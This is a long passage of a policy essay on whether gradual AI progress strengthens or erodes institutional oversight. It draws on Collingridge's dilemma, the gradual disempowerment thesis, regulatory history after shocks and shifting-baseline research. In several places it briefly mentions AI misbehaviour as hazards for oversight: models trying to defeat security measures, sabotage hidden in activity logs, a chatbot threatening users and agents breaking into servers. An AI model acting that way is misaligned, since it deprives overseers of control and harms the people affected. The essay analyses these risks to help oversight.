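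Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or social life. Today everyone knows those effects, but changing the car is very difficult because other things grow up around a technology and come to depend on it. Changing the technology then means changing them too.

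A hospital could get into the same position if it dismissed its medical typists and rebuilt its records around an AI system that transcribes consultations. If a serious fault came to light five years later, the typists would have found other jobs and nobody would have trained new ones. Doing without AI can become harder even before it is good enough to do the work, because people stop learning skills they expect it to replace.

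Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competition between firms or countries can narrow everyone's options, because they all try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts commissioned by large organisations can make things worse, since they tend to be too optimistic and to shield the favoured technology from criticism.

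Collingridge thought control was still possible if people made decisions they could correct, meaning that they could discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He favoured small steps and keeping several options open. This is partly an argument for gradual progress, and OpenAI's early case for iterative deployment resembles it.

A series of small steps can be hard to reverse. Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An AI company can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but the data centre that runs it has all four warning signs. If the company withdraws the model, the data centre's owners still need revenue from another one to pay for the building and equipment.

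Croy thinks the remedy depends on the foresight that Collingridge says people lack. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer can decide how much to spend only by estimating how likely and how serious mistakes will be. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. If successive AI models resemble one another, their effects should also be easier to forecast, and people would have some chance of acting before change becomes too expensive.

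History also suggests that late control is often possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that regulators in rich democracies have repeatedly caught up with technologies already in wide use. People who want controls often lose at first, but as the industry grows, its harms become harder to dismiss and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce them. Coal power was deeply entrenched in the United States, yet the estimated yearly deaths it caused from respiratory illness there fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, partly because of tighter controls.

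A serious problem for the view that gradual progress weakens oversight is that an industry's growth also strengthens the case for regulating it. More customers bring in more money for lobbying, but also more people with grievances and more data about what went wrong.

It is less clear how far the reassurance extends to AI. The article counts late control as a success only if controls arrive before the damage becomes sudden or irreversible. It finds that control has worked best where people already understood how a technology causes harm, as with pollutants, whose chemistry is the same whatever machine emits them. Control also worked well for nuclear power and aviation, where competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines. Control is harder when risks depend on how people respond to a technology, or when capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. AI looks more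 like a hard case on both counts. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, so regulators would at least know which companies to inspect.

### Institutions that need people less

The overseers discussed so far do not use their powers or find them too expensive to use. Overseers could also keep all their formal powers while those powers gradually lost their effect. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to the public as a whole.

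They think institutions serve people for two reasons. One is that people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which they consider easier to overlook, is that institutions need people. A government that relies on educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to fund schools and extend rights, and its soldiers can refuse an order. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and payments for labour are around 60%, so businesses have to pay people and then sell them things they want.

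If AI did most of the work, both reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and so need less from their citizens. Such a state can do without taxing them, buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else.

Citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. Firms replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. Tax revenue then comes more from AI profits and less from wages, and the firms use some of those profits to win support for further automation. Citizens might grow richer during this process, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

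Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs would shift the burden onto the state. People who once paid for the government would depend on it, while the government would need them less. A parliament might still have the legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system, but doing so would cut off its own revenue, and it might ask another AI system to explain the bill before voting.

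The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are strong before the oil money arrives may survive it. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and staff its army. No country has yet had a government that hardly needs its people, so the outcome in that case is unknown.

The theory is also a poor reason to want faster progress. "Gradual" in the title mostly means without a sudden jump. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, leaving employers with many rules about human workers and few about AI. Slower progress would help with that problem, even if it did nothing about the incentives.

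Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related process with a different outcome. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with "accumulative" risk, in which a series of smaller harms weakens society until another event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. For example, AI-assisted fraud might undermine trust in banks while fabricated news undermines trust in elections. A cyberattack that a country would have survived ten years earlier might then bring down several institutions at once.

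*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two accounts together as "gradual loss of control", but they call for different kinds of oversight. A government could fail to prevent Kasirzadeh's scenario if one agency handles fraud, another handles elections, and each finds its own problem tolerable. Somebody would need to monitor the combined strain. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which there may be no collapse to prevent, so somebody would need to measure dependence on AI instead. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

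Both accounts may underestimate how much people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause great upheaval before AI itself does. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

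This is a good objection to the premise that people will not notice, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their wealth to shape public opinion, and that police equipped with AI could stop protests before they had any effect. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Resistance also would not necessarily produce good oversight. An angry public might demand a ban on chatbots in schools but ignore how companies test their most capable models.

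Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the hospital example, preserving these options might mean keeping a few typists and occasionally running a clinic without the software. That would be cheap at first, but managers tend to cut such expenses after several years without needing them.

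### Awareness and the comparison with a jump

The most natural reply to the pessimists is that AI companies know about these risks. Barkett and colleagues concede that the companies are much more aware of them than NASA, the nuclear regulator or Boeing were at a comparable stage. AI safety is a recognised discipline, the main developers employ substantial safety teams, and researchers have written at length about how their own tests could fail.

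Awareness mainly weakens the first two premises. People who expect slow drift can look for it, and people who know that a record without incidents can mislead them can ask for new evidence with every model. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They have a point about NASA, whose engineers had openly recorded damage to the shuttle's seals for years. But those engineers knew about the hazard and had no name for the reasoning that led them to accept it. Staff at AI companies have read about both the hazards and this kind of reasoning, which ought to help at least a little.

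Awareness of the danger helps much less with the cost of stopping or the industry's influence. A finance minister can understand the danger and still have no way to pay for pensions without the money AI brings in. Awareness may even increase a company's influence. Barkett and colleagues note that safety commentary has become part of some developers' commercial identity, and a legislator may be more willing to trust a company that talks frankly about the risks.

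Another reply, which doesn't dispute the first four premises, is that the alternative, a sudden jump, would leave no oversight to erode. In the model's incident case, institutions have 20 units of oversight after ten years, far below the 100 they need. If dangerous AI arrived at the start, they would have none. Even badly eroded oversight could include some trained inspectors and a law that lets them enter the buildings they inspect.

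A pessimist could argue that a society surprised by a sudden jump in AI capabilities might find it easier to restrict AI, because it would not yet depend on the technology and the companies would not have spent ten years cultivating its politicians. This would help only if people had time to act, which they might not if the new system could do irreversible harm within days.

The reply therefore works well against anyone who would prefer a jump, but most pessimists about gradual progress don't. Their argument is more plausible as a comparison between two gradual paths, one taking five years and the other ten. Both give institutions a chance to build some oversight, but the longer path also gives them more time to let it decay. Comparing either path with a jump doesn't help us choose between them.

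## The view that institutions change only after shocks

Optimists and pessimists about gradual progress both assume that institutions change as time passes, for better or worse. On the third view, legislatures and agencies rarely act on forecasts, so the speed of AI progress matters less than whether it produces events large and clear enough to force a change. If this view is right, nearly all learning in the model from the first section would come from *E*, and most of *E* would come from two or three events.

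Proponents of this view often cite Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, Americans already knew about Soviet scientific advances but remained complacent until the launch showed them what those advances meant. By 1959, the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. The essay argues that the facts about AI risk are also public and have had little effect.

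### How a shock changes the agenda

Political scientists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why institutions change after shocks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon observed that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Civil servants may spend years refining a remedy while ministers worry about something else. Occasionally a crisis, or an election such as the US midterms of November 2026, lets someone attach a ready-made proposal to a problem while politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called this a policy window. It soon closes, so people who start drafting after the crisis are often too late.

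Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about "focusing events", which are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and become known to the public and officials at almost the same time. An industry usually hears of its own problems first and can influence how officials understand them, but a focusing event removes that advantage. The US Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

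In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a legislature can deal with only a few issues at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of officials, specialists and firms who mostly agree with one another. Policy then hardly changes, even if the problem grows, until the issue attracts wider attention and outsiders make large changes all at once. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

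Their account of American nuclear power counts against the view that institutions change only after shocks. The cosy arrangement around the industry was breaking down well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as opponents took their case to courts, state regulators and new congressional committees. Disasters may not set off every burst of policy change.

### Thalidomide

American drug regulation is the best example of learning from shocks. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sold a new drug. But the law had a weakness, because a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within a set period.

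In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back, using a power that Congress had created after an earlier disaster. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but Kelsey's use of that power limited the harm in the United States to 17 known cases, even though Merrell had handed out samples to doctors there.

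Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices. By the summer of 1962, his colleagues had weakened his bill considerably. In July, *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it without opposition, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Manufacturers now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve it explicitly.

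This fits Kingdon's theory very closely. Kefauver's allies already had a proposal to require proof of effectiveness, and the thalidomide scandal got it passed. The requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative.

The requirement has lasted more than sixty years despite criticism. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off. AIDS activists later demanded quicker access to experimental treatments. The government responded with faster routes to approval, but companies still generally have to show that a drug works before they can sell it.

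### Dodd-Frank and the regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve", tightening after a crisis and loosening when things are calm. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) explains this with the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Banks organise because each has a lot to lose from stricter rules, while investors and taxpayers mostly don't because each has only a little to gain from safer banks.

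A crisis temporarily reverses the industry's advantage, because people are angry and ambitious politicians benefit from organising them. Once the anger fades, the industry regains it. Regulators implement the new law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts it back.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets and required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged dangerous risks. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) recounts that regulators proposed in 2011 to let each large bank's board decide which employees, beyond its executives, could cause serious losses and so needed bonus restrictions. Regulators adopted neither this proposal nor the new rules they drafted in 2016.

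In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Coffee concedes that the old threshold was probably too low, so part of this was a sensible correction. But he points out that Countrywide, the largest American subprime lender before the crisis, was in the size range that Congress was exempting. Less than five years after the change, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $212 billion in assets.

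The theory fits some cases outside the United States poorly. Coffee notes that Europe reformed more slowly after 2008 but had not retreated from its reforms, perhaps because no single party can take control of the European Union's institutions. He traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, but Parliament passed the Bubble Act months before the crash. The South Sea Company supported the act because it wanted to suppress its competitors.

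The industry does not win every argument in calm periods, either. Ziegler and Woolley (2016) found in *After Dodd-Frank* that small advocacy groups had opposed the industry much more successfully than existing theories predicted. Coffee's curve is a plausible tendency, but its timing and depth seem to depend on who organises.

### What the rollback did at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It took large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

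The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" in the letter that opened its review. But the review's *Executive Summary* also lists the rollback and less assertive supervision among four main causes. The 2018 law had let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but it chose a lighter version. The Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

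Federal Reserve staff also examined how Silicon Valley Bank would have fared under the old rules. Its first supervisory stress test would have been in 2020, instead of 2024 under the new rules. The old liquidity rule required a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and Silicon Valley Bank would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. But it would have passed a separate test of its funding over a year.

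An extra $14 billion would not have saved a bank that expected to lose over $140 billion in two days. If the old rules had helped, they would probably have done so by exposing the weakness earlier and forcing managers to change course. Even that is uncertain, because the full liquidity rule would have applied to the bank only because of its foreign business, and the bank might have kept that business small enough to avoid the rule. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the causes are hard to separate when there is only one failure to study.

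Later reviews assigned the rollback a smaller role. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general attributed less intense supervision to the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That period is important because the bank did much of its growing then.

In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the initial findings of an independent review. She said she had asked for such a review in June 2023 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of Silicon Valley Bank's serious weaknesses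 by March 2022. Starling blamed supervisors' delay in acting on unclear authority and a culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain. It did not blame the 2018 changes or any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had overseen the lighter approach.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had earlier objected to Starling's connections to Quarles, accused the review of rewriting history. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews.

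The reviews disagree less than the politicians do. In 2023, staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting but no formal policy requiring it, which is consistent with there having been no directive. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow, so it does not affect the calculation that the old rules required more liquid assets. The rollback probably made the bank somewhat more fragile and its problems easier to miss, but bad management and hesitant supervisors could have caused it to fail under the old rules too.

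The failure has prompted changes, but not all of them tighten oversight. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Bowman is making regional leaders accountable for supervision. She also plans to raise size thresholds in line with inflation and economic growth, and to reconsider how the rules vary with a bank's size. Adjusting for inflation is reasonable, since inflation pushes smaller banks over a fixed threshold every year. Still, regulators are again considering looser rules three and a half years after a large bank collapsed.

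### Why one reform lasted

Coffee argues that rules survive when the public has a vivid villain and can see how the rule would stop him. American securities laws from the 1930s lasted about half a century with little change. The public drew a simple lesson from thalidomide, that somebody should check a drug before people take it. But after 2008, few voters could have said what a bank's leverage ratio should be, and almost everyone liked easy credit.

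The two reforms also differed in what happens when officials do nothing. A drug stays off the market if the FDA neglects its application, but a bank carries on if its supervisor neglects a warning. The 1962 amendments therefore guarded against harmful drugs even when officials did nothing, while Dodd-Frank depended on officials to keep acting through years when nothing seemed wrong. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to give positive evidence of safety before each release, so that official inaction would block a release, as it does for drugs.

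Drug companies also benefit from strict approval, because it reassures doctors and keeps out weaker competitors. The FDA uses its power all the time, whereas protections against a banking crisis may look useless for a decade. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. Deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933, has survived too, so financial reforms can last.

How long a reform lasts affects whether slow progress helps. Congress left Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold in place for eight years. If AI rules lasted equally long, rules adopted after a scare three years before AI became dangerous would still be in force when they were needed, but rules adopted after a scare twelve years before might not be. If progress were slow, keeping rules in force would then require either repeated shocks or a rule that can survive without them.

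### The dispute about AI warning shots

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether a shock will come in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who shared the room with two people the experimenters had told to ignore it.

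Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, quotes his prediction that, on average, people who wait will not act "until after it's essentially over".

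After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the writer Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", as quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. By definition, the disaster did not happen that time, so someone else can call the same event a minor bug that is easy to patch.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, doubts that even a recognised warning would help enough. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he points to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and still did not lead governments to prepare adequately for worse pandemics. He considers the replies that he may have misjudged what AI would require of governments, and that governments might respond better if the officials arguing for sensible measures are senior enough.

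South Korea's response to COVID-19 is also evidence against him. In 2015, an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there. The government then created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests, which it used within weeks of the country's first COVID-19 case. A fairly small shock had led to a specific and useful change. But most governments that had only watched the MERS outbreak were slower to test in 2020. A warning in one country may not prepare others, which is a problem if AI risks cross borders.

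*Preparing for a warning shot* questions the older assumption that AI would go from seeming fine to causing catastrophe with nothing in between. Capabilities have turned out to be uneven, and takeoff may be slow, so visible failures short of catastrophe look more likely. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such a failure. The essay recommends preparing especially for ambiguous warnings, which is good advice if Kingdon is right about how quickly policy windows close.

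It is unclear whether a warning can be both convincing and early. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning must be timely, visceral, sudden and at least partly unexpected. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that people would need to catch a capable model clearly trying to defeat its security measures. It also notes that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in another way. Less serious misbehaviour would appear earlier, but people could explain it away more easily.

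Even if institutions change only after shocks, how smoothly AI progresses still matters. Smooth progress should produce more failures before the worst one, but each may be only slightly worse than the last. A public used to AI agents breaking into small companies may not be shocked when they break into a large one.

### Rules made in a hurry

A shock can also produce the wrong response. Sputnik frightened Americans into building more rockets, and a frightening display of AI's power might persuade governments to build more powerful AI.

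Lawmakers in a hurry may also use a popular bill for unrelated purposes. Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015) criticizes Congress for adding disclosure rules about minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the financial crisis, while leaving the country's system of overlapping regulators largely unchanged. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano attributes the law's costly implementation to its political origins. She has proposed elsewhere that laws passed after crises should expire unless Congress renews them.

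Coffee agrees that rushed laws contain mistakes but thinks legislators usually correct them quickly once things calm down. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, led to audits that small companies could hardly afford, and regulators soon relaxed the audit requirements. His own theory suggests problems with both Romano's remedy and later corrections. Under Romano's remedy, the vote on renewal would probably come when the public had lost interest and the industry was strongest. If legislators relied on later corrections, the industry would have the most say over what counts as a mistake.

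If big reforms can pass only after a crisis, waiting for a calmer moment may mean getting no law at all. The practical answer is to draft and criticise proposals before a crisis, so that legislators have something better than their first idea. Time could be valuable for this preparation even if it rarely produces reform by itself.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down largely to four questions of fact:

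- **Do people notice slow change?** Optimists need the answer to be yes, and pessimists expect it to be no. On the shock view, people may notice perfectly well and still do nothing until an event makes it acceptable to act.
- **Do organisations learn from near misses?** Optimists think so, while pessimists think near misses make them more careless. On the shock view, organisations mostly ignore them, and only actual harm teaches them much.
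- **What drives revisions of company rules?** Besides new evidence and moves by competitors, the shock view points to public scares. It predicts that rules will tighten after them and loosen in between.
- **Whom does time favour in politics?** Optimists say the regulators, and pessimists say the industry. On the shock view, the industry has the advantage in most years and loses it briefly after a disaster.

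## Do people notice slow change?

People who expect gradual AI progress to dull the public's alarm often mention the boiling frog, a story that is false as biology. It says that a frog will leap out of hot water but sit still and die if the water warms slowly. A healthy frog actually tries to get out once the water becomes uncomfortable, and boiling water would probably injure it too badly to leap. In 1869, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that frogs stayed in the pot after he had removed their brains.

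People might still fail to notice slow change, as the frog is supposed to, and that idea has a better source. In a one-page 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal. If stocks have fallen by the time the next generation starts work, its members measure further losses from the lower level. A sea could lose most of its fish over a century without any one generation recording a great loss. Pauly's evidence was mostly anecdotal and included a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s complained about bluefin tuna tangling his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden.

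Pauly's process depends on old scientists retiring and young ones replacing them, which takes decades. Most of the officials who deal with AI in 2026 were already working when ChatGPT came out. The pessimists' first premise can hold over so short a period only if the baseline shifts fairly quickly within one person's memory.

### Getting used to the weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week among 2.18 billion Twitter posts, written by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared these counts with local temperatures, measured against the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week. Some counties had warmed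 or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could see whether people still remarked on an unusual temperature after years of similar ones.

People mostly did not notice slow changes in the weather. In cold weeks, temperatures 3°C below the old average led people to post more about the weather, but this effect disappeared in places that had had more than five such years in a row. The pattern suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Comments about humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

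People might stop mentioning heat because they have bought air conditioners and it bothers them less. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made people's posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure. People seem to have stopped treating these temperatures as news while still finding them just as unpleasant.

This is good evidence for a shifting baseline, although posting is only a rough measure of noticing. Someone may know that summers have become hotter and see no point in posting about it every year. The study also covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that people may find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to, and an AI agent breaking into a company's servers is more like one of these events than a change in average temperature.

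When people compare the weather with that of recent years, the change they perceive depends on how fast the climate is warming. Suppose a town warms by 0.04°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather four years earlier. They perceive a difference of 0.16°C in the tenth year and still 0.16°C in the eightieth, when the town is 3.2°C warmer than at the start. Ordinary variation between years would easily hide a difference that small. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, the average year this century was only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26% of years were cooler than they would expect.

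AI has been improving quickly. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a person whose baseline is four years out of date would perceive a difference of 56 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and the best model of November 2026. At a tenth of that pace, the same person would perceive a difference of 5.6 points, about as wide as the uncertainty around a single model's score. A shifting baseline therefore hides slow progress much better than fast progress, and the years since 2023 are a poor test of how well it hides slow progress.

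The calculation uses the lag for weather, but people may get used to software sooner. With a lag of one year, the perceived difference at the current pace would be 14 points. Nobody has estimated the lag for AI, and it probably varies from person to person. A programmer who changes models every few months may quickly forget the old one, while a judge who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may be startled by what chatbots can do now.

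### Slopes and thresholds

How a change is presented also affects whether it impresses people. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 Americans and told them about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

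People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. This is a moderate difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though only the temperature group had seen any temperatures. When the graphs used records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7, with 235 people in the analysis.

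A second experiment, with 392 people in the analysis, suggests one reason. In the lake group, 73% said the data contained a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of the temperature group, though the underlying change was gradual in both cases. Liu and colleagues found much the same error when they used a statistical model to look for a single break in the data. Temperatures vary a good deal anyway, so the model could fit a gradual rise as part of that variation. This is harder with a record of only "froze" and "did not freeze", and the model more often placed a break at a particular year.

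People usually cite the experiment to show how to make slow change vivid, but it is also evidence against the strong form of the boiling-frog claim. Participants who saw only a noisy, gradual slope still rated the change 6.6 out of 10. They had an advantage over people living through the change, because they saw eighty years of it in one sitting. A government that wants its officials to notice slow change in AI could cheaply give them the same advantage by showing them the whole record every year, including the oldest results.

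An institution tracking AI progress could turn gradual trends into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can complete a given cyberattack without help. Safety frameworks already do this when they name a capability that triggers a safeguard. A threshold gets attention, but it may also lead people to think that little changed before the model crossed it, or that gradual progress was a sudden jump. The answer may also be less clear than whether a lake froze, because a company's staff may have to decide whether a model that succeeds in two attempts out of ten "can" carry out the attack.

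### Small steps and the people who approve them

An inspector might approve one slightly worse product after another until she approves something she would have rejected if she had seen it first. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, recreated this situation in a laboratory. Seventy-six people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but one time in ten a computer checked the estimate, and they lost $5 if it was too far off.

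Half the participants saw the estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds, and approved 52% of them after the gradual climb but 24% after the jump. In a second study with 74 people, the approval rates over two rounds were 43% and 12%. They then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after the climb and $10.23 after the jump, so some people had apparently come to believe part of the exaggeration. Greed is a weak explanation because the average penalty for approving a $14 estimate nearly cancelled out the fee.

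This study would be the most relevant of the four to AI oversight, because its payments imitated those of an auditor whose client prefers good news, but there is little reason to rely on it. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the result. He added that he had never had access to the raw data and no longer stood by the paper's claims.

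Other experiments on small steps disagree. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew. But in four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had committed minor corruption first. All of these experiments concern people's own conduct, which may differ from how they judge someone else's. Still, the second result suggests that it is risky to watch AI companies only for slow drift, because a company could also abandon a safety test all at once, in the week a competitor releases a better model.

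### When problems become rarer or more common

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied how people's idea of a problem changes with how often they see it. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 coloured dots one at a time and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant mixture did not change.

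The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistency. It also appeared in more complicated judgments. In a study with 48 students, those who were shown fewer and fewer threatening faces began to judge more of the neutral faces as threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee, and those who were shown fewer and fewer clearly unethical research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

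If this carries over to AI, it contradicts one part of the pessimists' case, which is that a long run without disaster will make overseers relax. The experiments suggest that overseers who rarely see a serious fault may start to treat minor ones as serious. This would keep standards up or even raise them, the opposite of normalization, though it could be a nuisance for companies.

Evidence from the reverse case, in which something becomes more common, supports the pessimists. In a study with 22 students, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for one group and kept it constant for the other. The students who saw blue dots become common became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. The relevant regression coefficient was −8.1, compared with 12.5 in the first study, where blue dots became rarer. As AI systems spread and their faults multiply, people who deal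 with those faults every day may stop counting the milder ones as faults. On this evidence, normalization is more likely to follow a rise in incidents than a quiet period.

Levari and colleagues also tested whether the speed of the change matters. They made blue dots rarer in stages for some of 37 students and all at once for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly, and the confidence interval rules out a difference much larger than a third of the main effect. The students' judgment depended on how common blue dots had become, however quickly that happened. A sudden flood of AI faults might therefore narrow people's idea of a fault about as much as a gradual one.

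Judging coloured dots is very different from overseeing AI, and older research suggests the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in studies of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. A baggage screener who rarely sees a knife is more likely to overlook one. The two findings may describe different tasks, since the screener has to find something in a cluttered picture, while the student only has to classify a dot in plain view.

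Overseeing AI requires people to search thousands of pages of a model's activity for signs of sabotage and to decide whether a suspicious passage counts as sabotage. If faults become rare, people may search less well but judge more strictly. The organisation could then argue at length over trivial cases and miss the serious one. Planting known faults in the records, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans, would help to keep the searchers alert.

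### What Americans say about AI

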